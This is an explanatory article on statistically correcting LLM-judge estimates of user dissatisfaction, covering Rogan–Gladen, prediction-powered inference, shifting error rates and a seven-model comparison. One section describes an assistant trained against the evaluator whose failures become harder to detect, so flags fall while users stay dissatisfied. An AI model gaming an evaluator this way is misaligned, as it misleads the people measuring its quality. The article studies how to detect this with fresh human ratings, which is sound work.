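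The evaluator flags some dissatisfied turns correctly and some satisfied turns wrongly. If the true dissatisfied rate is p, the recall is r and the false-dissatisfied rate is f, then

flagged rate = r × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (r − f) × p

For the invented evaluator, r is 0.475 and f is 0.071, so the flagged rate is 0.071 + 0.404 × p.

| True dissatisfied rate | Rate the evaluator flags |
|---|---|
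| 0% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 9.2% |
| 12% | 12.0% |
| 16% | 13.6% |
| 30% | 19.2% |

The evaluator's misses and false alarms cancel out only when 12% of turns are dissatisfied. It overstates dissatisfaction for assistants below that rate and understates it for assistants above it, so every difference between assistants shrinks to about 40% of its true size. In the invented table, the flagged rate of 13.6% is fairly close to the true rate of 16% only because the true rate happens to be near 12%.

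Comparisons based on raw scores can mislead even when agreement is high. In simulations, Arawjo found that significance tests on raw LLM judge scores produce too many false findings. For many agreement statistics on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a small bias in favour of one system is more likely to produce a significant result when there is little random error.

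### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" and gave the adjustment. It solves the equation above for p:

estimated dissatisfied rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

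With the invented error rates, a system flagged at 13.6% has an estimated true dissatisfaction rate of (0.136 − 0.071) / 0.404, or 16%. A system flagged at 10% has an estimated rate of 7.1%, which matches the false-dissatisfied rate only by coincidence. The 3.6-point gap between the flagged rates therefore becomes a gap of about 9 points between the estimated rates.

The denominator, r − f, is Youden's J. If the evaluator flags dissatisfied and satisfied turns at the same rate, J is zero and the correction fails, because the flagged rate doesn't depend on the true rate. When J is small, the correction greatly magnifies errors in the other figures.

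The estimate can also be negative. A system flagged at 6% would have an estimated dissatisfied rate of −2.8%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often. The flagged rate may be low by chance, or the false-dissatisfied rate may be lower than the team thinks. The documentation for Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, but reporting "0% dissatisfied" would hide this inconsistency.

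### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are estimates, but several common intervals for the corrected rate treat them as known. This is true of three of the four standard intervals in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The fourth, from Rogan and Gladen, allows for uncertainty in the error rates but performs poorly.

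Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. Its standard error is roughly

√(flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + p² × r(1 − r) / m₁) / (r − f)

where n is the number of new turns the evaluator labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied turns in the human-rated set. The full method also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

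Suppose the evaluator flags 13.6% of 10,000 new turns, and the team takes the error rates from the invented table. The corrected rate is 16%, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 22.7%. Treating the error rates as exact would give an interval of 14.3% to 17.7%, about a quarter as wide. Uncertainty about the false-dissatisfied rate accounts for 55% of the variance, and uncertainty about recall accounts for 39%. The new turns account for only 6%, so having the evaluator label another 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

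For a system flagged on 6% of 10,000 turns, the interval is 0% to 3%, which is more informative than an estimate of zero alone. If the whole interval were below zero before truncation, the error rates would almost certainly be wrong for that system.

The difference between two systems' rates is easier to estimate than either rate alone if the same error rates apply to both systems. The false-dissatisfied rate then cancels out, and the difference is the gap in flagged rates divided by J. For the systems flagged at 13.6% and 10%, with 10,000 turns each, the estimated difference is 8.9 points, with an interval of about 5.6 to 12.2. This is clearly above zero, even though the separate intervals for the two rates overlap.

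#### Dividing the human ratings

Lee and colleagues also advise on how many of the human-rated turns should be dissatisfied. For a fixed total, their rule for the shortest interval is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1 / flagged rate − 1) × √(f / (1 − r))

For the invented evaluator this gives 2.3, so a set of 500 should contain about 150 dissatisfied turns instead of 80. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, but this evaluator misses more than half of the dissatisfied turns. Directly minimising the standard error gives about 135 dissatisfied turns. Either choice narrows the margin only from 6.9 points to about 6.7.

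A team cannot know which turns are dissatisfied until people have rated them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten turns of each kind to roughly estimate the evaluator's error rates, then choosing how many of each to rate. Finding extra dissatisfied turns requires oversampling and weighting, and the gain is small, so it is usually simpler to use a random sample.

#### When human ratings alone are better

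If the 500 human ratings came from the system the team wants to measure, they would give an estimate of 16% with a margin of 3.2 points, less than half the corrected estimate's margin. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than human ratings alone, assuming unlimited evaluator labels. If the evaluator is equally accurate on both kinds of turn, the correction is better only when that accuracy is above about 85% and neither label is too rare.

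None of the seven current LLM judges placed on this map, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task. Predicting users' own satisfaction is much harder than either task, so the correction is mainly useful for systems that have few or no human ratings.

Correcting for the judge's errors can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised the share of fully correct rankings from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, correction lowered it from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the votes instead, correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

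### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the evaluator's average on all turns and adds its average error on the human-rated ones:

estimated rate = flagged rate on all turns + (human rate − flagged rate on the human-rated turns)

In the invented table, users were dissatisfied with 16% of turns and the evaluator flagged 13.6%, so the evaluator's rate was 2.4 percentage points too low. If it flagged 13.0% of another 10,000 turns from the same assistant, the team would add 2.4 points and estimate that users were dissatisfied with 15.4%. The method works equally well for average scores. The users' average in the table is 4.26 and the evaluator's is 4.30, so the team would subtract 0.04 from the evaluator's average on the new turns.

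A refinement called PPI++ gives the evaluator only as much weight as it deserves:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on all turns − flagged rate on the human-rated turns)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the evaluator's labels. The best value depends on how closely those labels follow the human ones, and is about 0.44 for the invented evaluator.

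The following margins are for 500 human ratings and 10,000 further evaluator labels, all from the same assistant.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 3.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points |

The original method does slightly worse than ignoring the evaluator. PPI++ does slightly better, by about as much as 110 extra human ratings would. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the human-rated turns are a random sample of all turns. By the paper's formulas, fitting the true rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood would match PPI++ here.

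Whether the evaluator is worth including depends on the squared correlation between its output and the human ratings. Arawjo suggests that this should be at least 0.4 and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The invented labels give a squared correlation of 0.19. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best evaluator had a correlation of 0.36 with users' scores, which is 0.13 when squared. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge model, the same design reached 0.42 in the smaller test with 20 users, which is 0.18 when squared. By this rule, a team with fresh human ratings would gain very little from adding either evaluator. Arawjo's software also does not apply the correction when there are fewer than 15 human ratings.

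#### Choosing between the two corrections

The ranking changes when the human ratings come from a different system. Suppose the evaluator flags 10% of a new assistant's turns as dissatisfied, and the team has only the 500 old ratings. Prediction-powered inference would add the old error of 2.4 points and estimate a dissatisfaction rate of 12.4%. If recall and the false-dissatisfied rate are unchanged, the true rate is 7.1%. The evaluator now flags too many turns instead of too few, because satisfied turns are more common and more of them are wrongly flagged.

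In a simulation that held the judge's error rates fixed and varied the share of correct answers in the human-labelled set, Lee and colleagues also found that the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased while prediction-powered inference became biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that changing λ to remove this bias turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

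PPI++ is better when people have rated a random sample of the system's own replies. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the ratings come from another system with a different base rate, but only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on both systems.

### When error rates do not carry over

The error rates may well change. A new model may make fewer obvious mistakes but give more confident answers that miss what the user wanted, which are harder to spot in a transcript. New users may be stricter, so more of the dissatisfied turns are mild cases. Training an assistant to earn high scores from the evaluator is probably the most dangerous change, because it rewards any reply that avoids a flag. The flagged rate then falls whether the replies satisfy users or have flaws the evaluator overlooks.

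Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the resulting error. In the terms used here, it is

bias = (p × change in recall + (1 − p) × change in false-dissatisfied rate) / J

where J comes from the old system. At a true rate of 16%, a rise in the false-dissatisfied rate from 7.1% to 10% would make the corrected estimate 5.9 points too high. A fall in recall from 47.5% to 35% would make it 5 points too low. Small changes in the false-dissatisfied rate matter so much because most turns are satisfied.

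Error rates can differ between systems even if the evaluator treats them all alike. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three LLM judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps would get a lower score for the same success rate. Estimating an agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents gave results between 18.6 points too low and 9.7 points too high.

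Fiedler shows that this can reverse a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and an LLM judge graded their answers. The figures below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True difference | Raw judge labels | Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++, separate human labels for each model |
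|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. The correction with shared error rates increased the error in the estimated difference between the models, and every value in its 95% interval, −49 to −19, had the wrong sign. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the difference.

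The mathematics result is more worrying for satisfaction evaluators. The judge's J was 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models, close to the invented evaluator's 0.40, and the interval for the difference between the two models' values included zero. A team that checked this difference would have found no clear sign of trouble, yet the shared correction still produced a definite lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, but considers a small difference necessary, not sufficient, for sharing error rates.

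Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of conversation is a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long replies. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in machines, corrects each pool of recordings separately, using false-positive rates of 5% to 10% for clear cases and 15% to 30% for a pool with many hard ones. But each extra category needs its own human labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 categories, 600 human labels gave adequate coverage for only 21% of the runs, and 4,800 labels gave it for 80%.

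### What a small fresh sample reveals

Suppose a team trains its assistant against the invented evaluator and the flagged rate falls from 13.6% to 10%. With the old error rates, the corrected dissatisfied rate falls from 16% to 7.1%, which looks like a great success. The team then asks users to rate 200 randomly chosen replies from the new version, with these invented results:

| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator passes | Total |
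|---|---|---|---|
| User dissatisfied | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| User satisfied | 12 | 156 | 168 |

Users are still dissatisfied with 16% of the replies, so the assistant has not improved. The evaluator's false-dissatisfied rate is still 7.1%, but its recall has fallen from 47.5% to 25% because the assistant's failures have become harder to detect. Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates, a gap this large between the human rate and the corrected rate would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With a sample of 50, only a much larger change would be detectable.

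The fresh ratings also give a better estimate than the old error rates, whether used alone or combined with the evaluator's labels through PPI++. Ameur and colleagues tested a related method, which predicts each human label and then corrects the predictions with a random sample of real ones. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, using a single pair of error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials, even though the researchers had set those rates exactly. Using a random sample of human labels kept the bias below 0.3 points.

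A team can keep collecting a few random human ratings after deployment, but checking an ordinary 95% interval after every rating will eventually produce a false alarm. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, with checks after each of 3,000 runs, ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider. Their guarantee holds only while the true rate is stable, so after an update to the assistant, the team should start a new series instead of adding ratings to the old one.

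### The ranking of seven models

Wang and colleagues used their judge, given a memory of the user, to compare seven newer models without collecting human ratings of their replies. Each model wrote a reply at the same 300 points in earlier conversations, and the judge scored each reply. The predicted dissatisfaction rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.7%.

To check whether the evaluator's validation error rates could hold for these replies, we can estimate those rates from the published figures. In validation, dissatisfied F1 was 0.37 and about 15.6% of turns were dissatisfied. If the evaluator flagged the same share of turns, it made as many misses as false alarms, so its precision and recall were both 0.37. Out of every 100 turns, it would have missed about 10 dissatisfied ones and wrongly flagged about 10 of the 84.4 satisfied ones, a false-dissatisfied rate of about 12%. Wang and colleagues did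 not publish this rate, but assuming equal shares is reasonable because their calibration matches each user's past ratings.

The last column applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with these estimated error rates.

| Model | Turns flagged (of 300) | Predicted dissatisfied rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1.3% | −42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 2.7% | −37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2.7% | −37% |
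| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 4.7% | −29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 5.7% | −25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 6.0% | −23% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 41 | 13.7% | 8% |

Six of the seven corrected rates are impossible. With a false-dissatisfied rate of 12%, even a model that satisfied every user would receive about 35 flags in 300 turns. Chance is very unlikely to reduce that number to 18, let alone 4. The evaluator's error rates on these replies must therefore differ from those in validation, unless the 12% estimate is far too high.

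One likely cause is the calibration, which used a fixed map for the seven models but not in validation. The replies also differ. If most false alarms come from replies that only just satisfied the user, a model that writes better replies will trigger fewer of them, and its low flagged rate will partly reflect that quality. But the evaluator may also flag the newer models less often because of something in their style that users don't care about. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

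The predicted rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many users each model would disappoint. The order may still be informative, especially the wide gap between MiniMax M2.7 and the rest, though the evaluator's preferences could also explain that gap. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by at most four flagged turns, which is too few to separate them even on identical conversations. GPT-5.5 ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 on average satisfaction, the benchmark's main measure.

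Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a "lower-cost screening layer before user studies" and say that it does not replace human evaluation. A team could reasonably use it to decide which models to try with users first. To learn how many users are dissatisfied with each model, the team would need ratings of that model's own replies, preferably from the people who asked the questions.
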